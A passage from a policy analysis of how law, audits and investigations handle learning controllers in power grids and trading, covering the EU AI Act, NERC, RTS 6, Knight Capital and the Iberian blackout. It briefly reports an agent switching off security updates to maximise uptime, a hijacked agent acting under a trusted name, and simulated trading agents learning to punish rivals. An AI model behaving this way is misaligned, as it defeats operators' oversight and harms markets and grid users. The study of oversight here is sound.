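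Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, suggests an even narrower reading. In the text published by the German data-protection consultancy DATUREX, safety components of critical infrastructure directly protect the infrastructure, or people and property, but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". The examples are water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm control in cloud computing centres. Taken literally, this would exclude a controller that the grid could not run without, but include a pressure monitor beside it. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but cannot override its articles, and Article 6(1b) makes no exception for essential equipment.

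A controller that only saves energy, and whose failure would only waste energy, is therefore not covered. The better reading is that the law does cover a controller that could push a town's voltage to dangerous levels. But Annex III refers to systems "intended to be used" as safety components, so a provider could argue that coverage should depend on the purpose it states for the system. No court will have to settle this question until the duties apply.

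The provider makes this judgement first and may not have to record it. A provider that accepts that its system belongs in Annex III but considers it harmless must document why. If the provider instead concludes that its controller is not a safety component, the controller appears to fall outside Annex III and therefore outside the documentation requirement.

A utility can also end up with duties it cannot fulfil. If it turns an ordinary optimiser into a safety component, it becomes the provider, and the original supplier must normally hand over documentation, disclose known failure modes and allow testing. The supplier has no such duty if it clearly specified, for example in the sales contract, that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The utility could then be responsible for a reward function it has never seen.

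### The delay to December 2027

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment delayed them. The duties for infrastructure now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028. The European Commission proposed the amendment on 19 November 2025 in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and national governments approved it on 29 June. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. In the amendment, the European Union attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not yet set up enforcement authorities.

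The Act will apply to controllers already in service by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly after that date, although providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the December 2027 deadline can go on selling identical units afterwards.

Whether the Act covers a learning controller depends largely on whether retraining changes its design. Retraining with the same reward, observations and network architecture probably doesn't. If so, a company could install a controller in November 2027 and replace its policy every week for ten years without coming under the Act. Reducing the penalty for a voltage violation from 7 to 5 is harder to classify, because it alters only one number in a file but also changes the controller's objective.

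The Act treats newer controllers that keep learning in a similar way. Changes that the provider describes in advance and includes in its first assessment do not count as substantial modifications, so they do not need a new assessment. Nasdaq's approval works on the same principle, but the SEC examined Nasdaq's plan beforehand, while an infrastructure provider under the AI Act assesses its own.

The amendment removed machinery, including the controllers built into it, from the AI Act's direct scope. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation by August 2028. That regulation applies from January 2027 and would probably cover a combustion controller like the one at Jebel Ali. Under it, machines must allow a log of the versions of safety software uploaded to them, kept for five years after each upload. The AI Act has no equally clear rule about software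 versions for a voltage controller.

### Reliability standards in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding standards for the high-voltage grid in the United States, Canada and part of Mexico. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. According to *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation*, which NERC sent to the US energy department in April 2024, there are more than 1,800 registered entities and more than 100 standards. Local distribution is outside NERC's remit. If the overvoltage on Wednesday arose on a town's own network, an American household would have to go to its state utility commission.

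NERC's operating standards assign authority to companies and people. A transmission operator, the company in charge of a section of the grid, must act to keep its area reliable, and it can give other companies instructions that they must normally follow. It must staff its control desk with certified people. It also sets the voltages that power stations have to maintain, and the stations must tell it when their automatic voltage control changes status. These duties remain when the company installs a learning controller. If the controller sends a bad set point, the transmission operator has still failed to control the voltage, regardless of its contract with the supplier.

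These rules are clearer about who is accountable than about what the records must contain. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection cyber security standards require companies to list the software on their more important control systems, authorise changes to it and log security events such as failed logins. A utility could treat each retrained policy as a new version of custom software, which would create a dated record of every update. It could also argue that retraining changes only the program's parameters, not the program itself. HSI's *AI in the Control Room*, a blog post from a training company that sells to utilities, notes that the standards were not written with self-learning or frequently updated systems in mind, and advises utilities to ask who approves models and how they track updates. Security logs are designed to detect intruders, so even a complete one would not contain the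 policy's observations or the alternatives it rejected.

NERC's 2024 comments focus more on what AI could do for the grid. NERC lists voltage control among the possible uses, suggests that protection settings could adapt automatically, and expects AI tools to let less experienced operators do the work of senior ones. According to a footnote, the list comes from a review of public material, some of it AI-generated, and NERC calls its view preliminary. Having less experienced operators rely on AI is hard to reconcile with human oversight, because an operator who needs the software to do the job is poorly placed to notice when it is wrong.

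NERC followed this with a 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The paper treats machine learning as support for system operators, not a replacement. That fits the assumption behind the standards, but the paper is not binding, so a company that let a reinforcement learning policy act directly would not break any rule merely by departing from it.

Federal policy has since moved away from general rules on AI. NERC wrote its comments in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in several countries published the most relevant later document, a set of principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The principles cover machine learning in general and recommend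 human oversight and a safe fallback if the AI fails. They suit a voltage controller better than the better-known 2026 guidance on AI agents, but they are advisory, so a NERC auditor cannot enforce them.

### Trading rules and named managers

Investment firms that trade by algorithm face more detailed duties under RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets. The standard has applied since January 2018, and Britain kept its own version after leaving the EU. It does not distinguish between hand-written rules and trained policies, so it would cover the agents in the collusion experiments if an investment firm used one in a real market.

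The firm must test an algorithm before using it, and a person designated by senior management must authorise its deployment and any substantial update. For each material change to the software, the firm must record when it happened, what it was, who made it and who approved it. A firm that buys its software remains fully responsible for compliance. The firm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once, and its monitoring must raise an alert within five seconds of a problem. It must also review its trading systems and produce a validation report every year.

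In the Wednesday example, a record of this kind would have identified the person who approved Sunday's policy. Its weakness is the word "material", because a firm that considers weekly retraining routine might record only the design of the retraining process. The firm's file would then show one approval for fifty different policies a year.

Regulators can ask a firm to describe its trading strategies, parameters, limits and tests. They could obtain much of the reward function this way, but the firm may answer in general terms. For example, a firm could truthfully describe either speculator in the study by Dou and colleagues as an agent that "maximises trading profit within its risk limits". The firm's tests must check that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading. Two agents that both hold back their orders could pass, because their trading looks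 calm and each firm tests only its own agent. Reports of completed transactions identify the algorithm behind each decision, which would help a regulator that suspected two firms to find the right programs.

The EU regulates wholesale electricity and gas trading through the Regulation on Wholesale Energy Market Integrity and Transparency (REMIT). An amendment that took effect in May 2024 added duties for algorithmic trading modelled on those in finance. A company that lets an algorithm decide the price, quantity or timing of its orders must notify its national regulator and ACER, the EU's energy regulators' agency. It must also have risk controls, test its systems, keep records that let the regulator check compliance, and describe its strategies on request. The two battery owners in the earlier example would therefore have to disclose that they used algorithms, which would give the regulator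 a list of companies to check for the punishment pattern found in simulations. Most countries require less of the owner of a grid controller.

REMIT and RTS 6 make companies answerable, and Britain's Senior Managers regime makes individuals answerable too. The regime began with banks in 2016 and covered most other financial firms by the end of 2019. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably have taken. Firms must also certify every year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed replacing the statutory certification rules with lighter ones.

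The regime comes close to meeting one half of Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's tracing condition, which requires somebody to know that others can justly hold them to account for what the system does. It does less to meet the other half, which requires the same person to understand the system. A manager could take reasonable steps by commissioning competent tests without ever learning how the reward works. The regime also does not cover power companies. If a trading desk and a grid control room in London each used a learning controller, a named person would answer to a regulator for the trading desk's controller, but the regulator would normally pursue only the company over the grid's.

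### Cyber security agencies on AI agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA announced guidance on agentic AI from six agencies in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States. The agencies are CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of the other four countries (CISA, 2026).

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies observe that AI agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They recommend using agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving it broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. A grid company that followed this advice would not let a language-model agent set voltages. The guidance is much less useful for an RL policy, since it mainly concerns agents built on language models.

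One of its examples applies equally well to both kinds of software. An agent whose goal is to maximise a system's uptime might switch off security updates because they require restarts, which is a form of reward misspecification. Another example shows how a complete log can mislead. An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, inherits the agent's excessive permissions, and changes contracts and approves payments. Every action appears in the log under the trusted agent's name and looks legitimate. An infrastructure company whose controller and maintenance software shared one account could face the same problem, because its log would list the set points accurately but not show who had sent them.

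The agencies warn that "governance mechanisms designed for human actors do not always translate effectively" to autonomous agents. They also advise organisations to manage AI within their existing cyber security arrangements rather than as a separate discipline. These positions are compatible, but a company deciding whether its old procedures are good enough could read the first as a reason to change them and the second as a reason to keep them.

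### The rules compared

The table sets each of these rules against the three failures.

| Rule | Must anyone disclose the reward? | Must anyone keep a usable audit trail? | Who has to answer? | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for safety components | Largely, to the authorities: aims, design choices and parameters | Partly: automatic logs for at least six months, with contents mostly unspecified | Provider and deployer, each for its own duties | Binding from 2 December 2027 |
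| NERC standards | No | Partly: software changes and security events, but not the policy's reasoning or alternatives | The registered power company | Binding |
| RTS 6 and MiFID II | On request, as a description of strategy and parameters | Mostly: orders, and material changes with the name of the approver | The trading firm, even for software it bought | Binding |
| REMIT | On request, as a description of strategy and parameters | Partly: enough for the regulator to check compliance | The company that trades | Binding |
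| Senior Managers regime | No | No | A named manager as well as the firm | Binding in Britain, finance only |
| Five Eyes guidance on agentic AI | No | Recommends continuous monitoring | Creates no legal duty | Advisory |

Responsibility is the best-covered column. Every binding rule identifies at least one company that must answer to a regulator, and that company cannot use the software's behaviour as an excuse. The rules cover suppliers less well. Under NERC's standards and RTS 6, the regulator deals with the customer, which has to obtain the facts from its supplier by contract. The AI Act is the exception, because it puts duties directly on the supplier and requires the provider and its component suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical access the component suppliers will give. DLA Piper expects such contracts to cover logging, model updates, failure modes and audit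 rights, among other things.

The law is weakest on reward disclosure. Only the AI Act requires a company to document what its controller optimises and why before anyone has complained. That requirement covers only safety components and does not take effect for another year. US stock exchanges face stronger requirements on this point than most power companies, because they must file their rules and comply with Regulation SCI.

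### How fast controllers, inspectors and lawmakers move

The Jiangsu prototype is reported to act every five minutes and receive a new policy twice a week. A controller operating at these rates is a test case for the claim, often made by critics, that AI has outpaced the law.

| Event | Time it takes, or interval | Actions in that time | New policies in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's required check of the state of the transmission grid | 30 minutes | 6 | Usually none |
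| Minimum retention of logs under the AI Act | 6 months | 53,000 | 52 |
| The AI Act's 2026 amendment, from proposal to entry into force | 250 days | 72,000 | 71 |
| NERC audit of a transmission operator, at least | 3 years | 315,000 | 313 |
| AI Act, from first proposal in April 2021 to the infrastructure duties | 6.6 years | 696,000 | 690 |

A high number of actions between audits is weak evidence of a problem. A conventional voltage regulator also acts hundreds of thousands of times between audits, but inspectors don't need to review each action because the regulator follows the same rule throughout. If they understand the rule on the day of the audit, they also understand how the regulator acted last year.

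Retraining removes that advantage, so the last column matters more. An auditor who examines only the current policy every three years sees one version out of 313, or 0.3 per cent. The others may have behaved much like it, but if the company has deleted them, the auditor cannot check. A duty to keep every version, like the one Nasdaq accepted, would close most of this gap without extra inspections. The AI Act's minimum for logs would not, because a company that kept only six months of them would have discarded five-sixths of the record by the time of the audit.

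Legislators are slower still, but they do not need to pass a new law for each policy a controller learns, as long as a rule written in general terms still fits. The 2026 amendment suggests that writing such a rule can be hard. In 2024 the EU adopted duties that depended on technical standards. The standards were still not ready two years later, and the EU postponed the duties by 16 months. In that time a controller retrained twice a week would go through another 139 policies. The amendment also shows that the EU can change its law in eight months, about as long as the SEC took to approve one order type.

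### Duties that do not depend on the technology

Many lawyers and regulators would say that infrastructure companies do not need special rules for learning controllers because general rules already bind them. A utility must keep voltages within limits and a trading firm must not manipulate the market, whether a person, a droop rule or a neural network makes the decision. Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, took a similar approach in its May 2025 guidance on AI, which recommends good practice and leaves existing licence duties unchanged.

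This argument is fairly strong. General duties already apply, whereas the AI Act's start date has moved once and could move again. Companies have no reason to describe a controller as an optimiser instead of a safety device, because the general duties apply either way. These duties also cover conventional software that is just as badly documented. RTS 6 is the best evidence for this view, since it was written without RL in mind and still produces more useful records than most of the alternatives. On Wednesday, the utility would have broken its voltage duty at 1.15 per unit without any argument about recital 55, and the households could have pursued compensation separately.

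But a duty about results takes effect only when the result is outside the limit. The European standard for public electricity supply, EN 50160, allows the voltage at a home to be up to 10 per cent above nominal in normal operation. Suppose a controller holds one street at 9 per cent above nominal for years because this cuts losses elsewhere. Appliances on that street may wear out sooner, and some of its solar panels may switch off on sunny days. The company has broken no rule, so nobody has a reason to open an investigation that would reveal the controller's reward. A conventional controller might cause the same problem, but an engineer could find the target voltage in its settings.

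Most energy regulators have general powers to demand information from the companies they license, and those powers would normally cover a reward formula as well as a maintenance record. A regulator could therefore request the formula without new legislation, but it would receive only the information the company already had. If the engineers had adjusted the penalty in the formula by hand until the controller behaved well, as in several of the grid experiments, the company could provide the penalty's value but not the reason for it, because no general duty would have required anyone to record one.

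## Inspections, surveys and accident investigations

A regulator that demands a company's records can learn only what those records contain. Inspectors, auditors and accident investigators have seen what records some companies keep. Few of them have examined a learning controller, so most of their findings concern AI or automation in general.

### Ten trading firms

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) checked ten firms that trade with their own money against RTS 6, the EU-derived standard for algorithmic trading. According to the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, then requested more data and looked closely at particular areas, partly through meetings with the firms. The FCA does not describe running any algorithm itself, so its findings show more about how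 firms manage their software than about how the software behaves. The findings apply to all automated trading, and the review does not mention AI or RL.

All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls, which automatically stop an order before it reaches the market if, for example, it is far too large. But some firms had not clearly defined or documented who owned these controls or the post-trade controls, which monitor what the firm has already bought and sold. Some also did not make clear who was in charge of key steps in releasing an algorithm, and some inventories did not name the people approved to operate each one. If someone at one of these firms had set a limit too high, the FCA would have known which firm to contact, but the firm might not have known which of its staff was responsible.

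Most firms kept complete inventories of their algorithms, and many of these inventories included a written description of what each algorithm was meant to do. These descriptions are the closest thing in the review to disclosure of a reward, although they do not give the reward's weights.

The firms' handling of changes was more encouraging. Most had a consistent definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not, and some looked for changes that staff had wrongly treated as immaterial. Either practice would make it harder for a firm that retrains its controller weekly to introduce fifty new control policies a year on one approval. Other firms had out-of-date internal policies or had not written down what counted as material.

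Testing varied more. Some firms simulated too narrow a range of market conditions, and some had no written testing procedure. Some tested mainly whether an algorithm would run properly, and relied on surveillance after trading to catch market abuse. Firms that used a supplier's algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed them. The utility in the Wednesday example likewise accepted the vendor's tests without running any of its own.

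Surveillance then has to catch what the tests don't cover. Some firms had not invested enough to keep up with the scale and complexity of their trading, and some had only a few people to handle a large number of alerts. Compliance staff at some firms also lacked the technical knowledge to challenge how an algorithm traded. Such a firm would have little chance of noticing that its agent had learned to punish a rival, since even the researchers who built the simulated markets needed specially designed tests to see it.

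The FCA reports that "some", "many" or "most" firms had a strength or weakness, without giving numbers. Among ten firms, "some" could mean two or five, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from the review. The FCA doesn't explain how it chose the ten, except that they included large, medium and small firms. It found that self-assessments had improved since a similar review in 2018.

Every firm received individual feedback. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, adds that the regulator used attestations with two of the firms, meaning that they formally confirmed they had done, or would do, what it expected. The FCA had made no further data requests since completing the review. This is weak evidence about its long-term supervision, because the reply dates from September 2025, only weeks after the review was published.

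### How well financial firms understand their AI

The FCA and the Bank of England also survey financial firms about AI. The Bank published the results of their third survey in *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024). Three-quarters of the 118 respondents were already using AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Respondents said that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making.

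Most of that automation still involved people. According to Financial Reporter's *75% of financial services firms using AI*, 24 per cent of those automated uses were semi-autonomous, meaning the software made some decisions alone but was designed to involve a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Taken literally, that is about 13 per cent of all uses. Only 2 per cent of uses were fully autonomous.

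The firms were less confident about how their AI works. Nearly half of those using AI said they only partly understood it, while about a third claimed a complete understanding, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. Bought-in software is an obvious reason, since outside suppliers provided a third of all uses, almost double the share in 2022.

In the same survey, 84 per cent of firms said they had somebody accountable for their approach to AI. If both percentages are for the same group of firms, at least 30 per cent had an accountable person but only a partial understanding of the technology. Such a firm would meet Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's tracing condition only if that person understood the AI better than the firm as a whole did.

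These are the firms' own answers, and nobody tested them. A firm that reports a partial understanding may be more honest than one that claims a complete understanding of a large neural network. The figures also cover uses ranging from fraud detection to customer service. techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024) reports that foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most chatbots, make up 17 per cent of uses. Any learning controllers would be among the other 83 per cent. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* still relied on the 2024 figures and reported that the two regulators were working on an update.

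Views about accountability differ outside Britain too. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, reports that regulators, firms and vendors disagreed about how to share responsibility. According to the survey, errors become harder to detect as firms automate more of their decisions.

### New York asks its utilities

No comparable survey has covered American power companies, but New York has begun to collect similar information. On 17 September 2026 the state's Public Service Commission, which regulates utilities, voted to make them report twice a year on their use of AI. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, describes this as an audit of gas, water and electric utilities, but it is closer to an inventory than an inspection because the utilities describe their own systems.

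The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) calls the requirement one of the first of its kind in the United States. Utilities must explain how they use AI and what kind of model each use involves, such as classical machine learning or generative AI. The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, said that AI had already benefited New Yorkers but that new tools bring risks. The concerns included privacy and AI models that make things up. Dennis DiBari, of the department that supports the commission, described the growing use of AI in critical infrastructure as a threat that had not existed a few years earlier.

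Most of the AI uses that prompted the vote did not involve controllers. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service. An outage model can mislead a repair crew if it wrongly predicts where a storm will cut the power, but it does not set voltages on the grid.

A learned voltage controller would presumably count as classical machine learning, as would a model that forecasts tomorrow's demand. The commission could tell them apart only by how the utility described its use of the software. If the utility described that use as "voltage optimisation", the commission would still need to ask whether the software acts directly or only gives advice, what its reward is and how often the utility retrains it. The commission is well placed to ask because it regulates local networks.

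The utilities had 60 days, until mid-November 2026, to make their first filings. National Grid, one of the largest, said it would provide the inventory. The September coverage was too early to include any results, so for now New York's order is evidence of what a regulator did not know about its utilities and how simple its first questions had to be.

### Risk assessments without probabilities

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found a similar lack of basic information in Washington. President Biden's executive order on AI, since revoked, gave the agencies that oversee critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examines all 17 assessments, produced by nine agencies. GAO used federal guidance to list six things a sound assessment should do, then checked each document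 against the list.

None of the 17 assessments fully completed all six steps. Every assessment identified uses of AI in the sector, 15 fully documented their methods, and 16 proposed ways to reduce the risks. But only one estimated the likelihood of any risk, and none combined likelihood and harm into a level of risk. As a result, no agency could fully match its remedies to its risks.

An agency cannot decide which faults to deal with first without knowing how likely they are. Suppose one fault in a sector's AI would cause $10 million of damage and happens about once in five years, while another would cause $200 million but happens once in 200 years. The first costs $2 million a year on average and the second $1 million. An assessment that gave only the size of the harm would rank the second fault above the first.

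GAO attributed the gaps partly to the short deadline and largely to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose assessment template did not cover everything on the list. It recommended that DHS quickly correct the guidance, and DHS agreed. As of February 2026, GAO listed the recommendation as open, with completion expected on 31 March 2027, more than two years after the report. DHS explained that the government had paused related infrastructure policy for a review.

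GAO audited the agencies' documents and did not inspect any company's AI. It also kept the sectors anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how well the energy assessment did. Its findings cover AI in general, including attacks that use AI, and are not specific to RL.

### Idaho's ranking of what could go wrong

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to addressing learning controllers. This white paper, which Idaho National Laboratory wrote for the US energy department, covers transmission and distribution, the long-distance and local parts of the grid. The laboratory did not inspect or survey utilities, so the paper is an expert review of what they might be doing, based on research papers, news reports and suppliers' product pages.

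Stewart and colleagues report that researchers have studied deep RL for grid tasks such as dispatching batteries and switching lines, but say the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation in practice. Their main example of a successful automated system, which they do not describe as RL, is at the utility Entergy Louisiana. It uses smart-meter data to predict which transformers are about to fail, and reportedly reroutes power around problems.

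They also ranked uses of AI by how much damage a failure or attack could do. They put autonomous control of the grid in the highest category, but rated the consequences of doing without it as only moderate. On those ratings, a utility has more to lose from a bad autonomous controller than from waiting for a better one. But the ratings are the laboratory's judgements about imagined failures, and they cover severity but not probability, which is the same gap GAO found in the federal assessments.

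They warn that after an AI-enabled device causes an incident on the grid, it may be unclear whether the manufacturer, the AI vendor, the utility or the operator is liable. That is less reassuring than NERC's standards might suggest, but it doesn't contradict them, because a utility can owe its regulator an explanation while the four parties argue in court about who pays.

Smaller utilities tend to buy AI instead of building it, and often cannot persuade a supplier to adapt its product. Stewart and colleagues also worry that some AI companies will not last. If a supplier closed after delivering a trained policy, the controller could keep running for years after the only copy of its reward function was lost.

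To introduce the AI cautiously, they suggest letting it recommend actions first, then automating specific functions once it has met a clear standard, such as being right 99 per cent of the time. That standard would be too low for the voltage controller in the earlier examples, which makes 288 decisions a day and could still pass while getting about three of them wrong. The size of the errors also matters more than their number, because a set point that wastes a little energy and one that burns out a town's boilers would each count as one mistake.

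### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Accident investigations show how useful records are after a serious failure. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of US shares, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its software followed fixed rules and did not use machine learning.

Knight had updated SMARS, the program that split customers' large "parent" orders into small "child" orders and sent them to the market. The new code reused an order marker, or flag, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had never deleted it. According to Feldman's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, a technician failed to copy the new code to one of the servers, and nobody checked.

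That server, one of eight, read the flag in the old way and started Power Peg. It should have stopped once a parent order was complete, but in 2005 engineers had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg afterwards. Power Peg therefore kept sending child orders. Knight made about 4 million trades in 397 million shares from 212 parent orders.

The investigators could reconstruct this in detail because Knight still had the code, its history and the orders. They also had 97 emails that Knight's system had sent to staff before the market opened, which referred to SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alarms, and staff did not act on them. They might have prevented the accident if somebody had been responsible for reading them.

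The SEC held the company responsible, not the technician. Its order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), attributes the uncopied code to missing procedures, since Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check such an update. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3 per cent of what it had already lost, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule, which requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders directly to exchanges. No individual faced charges, so no operator became what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

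Responsibility was easy to assign partly because Knight had written and operated the software itself. In the Wednesday example, an investigator might need three sets of legal powers, or the cooperation of three companies, to piece together the same kind of account.

A learned policy would have made parts of the investigation harder. Investigators could have found just as easily that one server was running the wrong version, as long as each server recorded its version, but they would have had more trouble explaining why that version misbehaved. An engineer reading the Power Peg code could find where the program should have counted completed trades. With a neural network, investigators would have had to run the old policy on the recorded orders and see when it kept trading. They might also have struggled to decide whether it had malfunctioned at all, because a policy that trades somewhat too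 much can look like one following an aggressive strategy.

Knight's staff then suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers began to run Power Peg as well, which made the losses worse. Engineers who distrust a learning controller's retrained policy will also be tempted to bring back the previous one. That is safe only if the rest of the system has not changed in the meantime. If a grid company had reassigned one of the policy's inputs from one substation to another, the old policy would misread it just as the old code misread the flag.

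A simple, enforced limit would have contained the damage whatever the software was doing. The account in which the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders, and the firm built up positions worth billions. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a law firm's analysis, lists among its lessons the need for controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Such a control would work equally well on a learned policy.

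### The Iberian blackout

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their electricity. Although no investigation has blamed a learning controller, the blackout is the closest real comparison with the Wednesday example, because excessive voltage brought down the grid and several parties had some control over the voltage.

About half an hour earlier, power had begun to swing across the European grid. Operators at Red Eléctrica, which runs Spain's transmission system, calmed the swings by reducing exports and connecting more lines. Both measures tended to raise the voltage, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power. Shortly before 12:33 a transformer near Granada disconnected a group of generators, and generators near Badajoz and Seville soon disconnected too. These plants had been absorbing reactive power, so each loss pushed the voltage higher and caused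 more plants to disconnect. The grid collapsed within about half a minute of the Granada loss.

Investigators could follow events this short because substations had recorded voltages and currents many times a second, with time stamps from satellites. The investigators also had disturbance recordings from power stations, the plants' schedules and the control room's logs. They had much less data on small solar installations, many of which report little to the grid operator. A European panel of grid operators and regulators reported difficulty getting good data from some of the companies involved. The Spanish government withheld the names of individual plants from its published report, so the public could not check which plant had done what.

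The parties agreed about much of the sequence of events but not about who was responsible. In June 2025 the government's committee criticised both sides. It found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few conventional power stations to control the voltage and had not replaced one that became unavailable the evening before. It also found that several of the stations that did run had not absorbed as much reactive power as the rules required. Some plants also appeared to have disconnected before the voltage on the transmission grid reached a level that justified it.

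Red Eléctrica blamed the power stations and defended its planning. The association representing the largest power companies replied that controlling the voltage was Red Eléctrica's job. The European panel investigated technical causes, not legal liability, and its final report in March 2026 described several interacting factors. The problem of many hands arose here despite written rules and detailed records, and without the added complication of machine learning.

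Investigators could at least read how most of Spain's wind and solar plants were supposed to respond. These plants held a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant generating 100 MW absorbs about 20 megavars of reactive power. If it cuts its output to 50 MW, it absorbs only about 10. Anyone who knows the rule can therefore predict that a rapid cut in solar output will leave more reactive power on the grid and raise the voltage, even if the voltage is already too high.

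If each plant had been running a learned policy, the investigators would have had no such rule to read. They would have needed archived copies of every policy and of everything each one observed that morning, and then a simulation in which the policies reacted to one another.

The time between a controller's actions would also matter. A policy that acts every five minutes would probably not have acted during the final half-minute. Its contribution, good or bad, would come from the set points it had chosen earlier, so an investigator who kept only the records from the collapse itself would miss it.

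Some questions would be no harder for investigators to answer if a reinforcement learning controller were involved, and one might be easier. The rules required certain power stations to absorb a given amount of reactive power, and investigators can compare that amount with the measurements whatever kind of controller a station uses. To find out why people in a control room made a decision, investigators have to interview them, and people forget or become defensive. If a learned policy had made the decision, investigators could rerun an archived copy with one more power station available and see whether the decision changes.

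### Failures of learning controllers

None of these inspections, surveys and investigations attributes an infrastructure failure to a learning controller, but none was designed to look for one. They are no substitute for a systematic search of incident databases and regulators' case files, so the number of such failures is unknown.

| Evidence | What it concerns | Why it could miss a learning controller's failure |
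|---|---|---|
| FCA review | Any automated trading | It examined procedures, not losses |
| Bank of England and FCA survey | AI in general | It asked about use and understanding |
| New York's reports | AI in general | They ask about types of model and how utilities use them |
| GAO audit | AI in general | It examined federal agencies' documents, not companies' records |
| Idaho white paper | AI in general, with a short passage on RL | It ranked possible failures, not actual ones |
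| Knight Capital and Iberian investigations | Conventional automation and human decisions | Each covers a single accident |

The only finding specific to RL, in the Idaho paper, is about what researchers have studied, not how any controller in service has performed.

Even a careful search of incident databases could miss cases. Public collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news reports, and a journalist covering the Wednesday overvoltage would probably write about ruined boilers. The utility might give the cause as incorrect set points in its report to the regulator. A search for "reinforcement learning" would then miss both records of the event.

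Someone would first have to establish that a learned policy had chosen the set points. The vendor would know but would have little reason to volunteer this. A more reliable search would start from a list of the companies that use learning controllers and then check each one's incidents. New York's reports could eventually supply part of that list, if the utilities describe what their software does in enough detail.

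## Tests of the proposed remedies

An investigator could use a list of the companies that run learning controllers to decide which companies to examine, but would not learn from it what those controllers optimise or who approved them. Researchers have proposed several remedies for such gaps, and most have had some kind of trial, usually in simulation.

### Reward Reports

A standard document called a Reward Report is the remedy aimed most directly at undisclosed reward design. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers write one before a system enters service and revise it as the system and its surroundings change. The form has six parts, and the table adds what the vendor and the utility might have written in the week before the Wednesday accident.

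| Part | What the designers must state | Possible entry for the voltage controller |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | The utility and the vendor; new version in service since Sunday |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures in the reward, the measures monitored outside it, and known failures | Losses and voltage violations are in the reward; complaints about damaged appliances are not |
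| Institutional interface | Whose role the system takes over, whom it affects, and how they can contest its decisions | It affects households and shops, which have no way to contest a set point |
| Implementation | How the designers chose and scaled the reward's terms, what the system observes, and how often it retrains | The penalty for a violation and the reason for it; weekly retraining on recent snapshots |
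| Evaluation | The tests, and how well they predict behaviour in service | Passed the usual tests; no snapshot included the line being out |
| System maintenance | When to revise the report, what events should prompt a revision, and a log of changes | Revise before any planned outage |

The fifth entry might have prevented the accident. It would have required the vendor to write down that its tests included no such outage, and the utility, which knew the maintenance schedule, could have read that statement.

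Gilbert and colleagues regard the log of changes as the main difference between their reports and earlier documents such as model cards, which describe a trained model at one moment. They completed reports for four systems: Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero, the film-recommendation site MovieLens, and Project Flow, a research project on traffic control.

The MovieLens report shows how much a short entry can reveal. The site ranks films by a weighted sum that counts as its reward:

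$$0.9 \times \text{rank of predicted rating} + 0.1 \times \text{rank of recent popularity}$$

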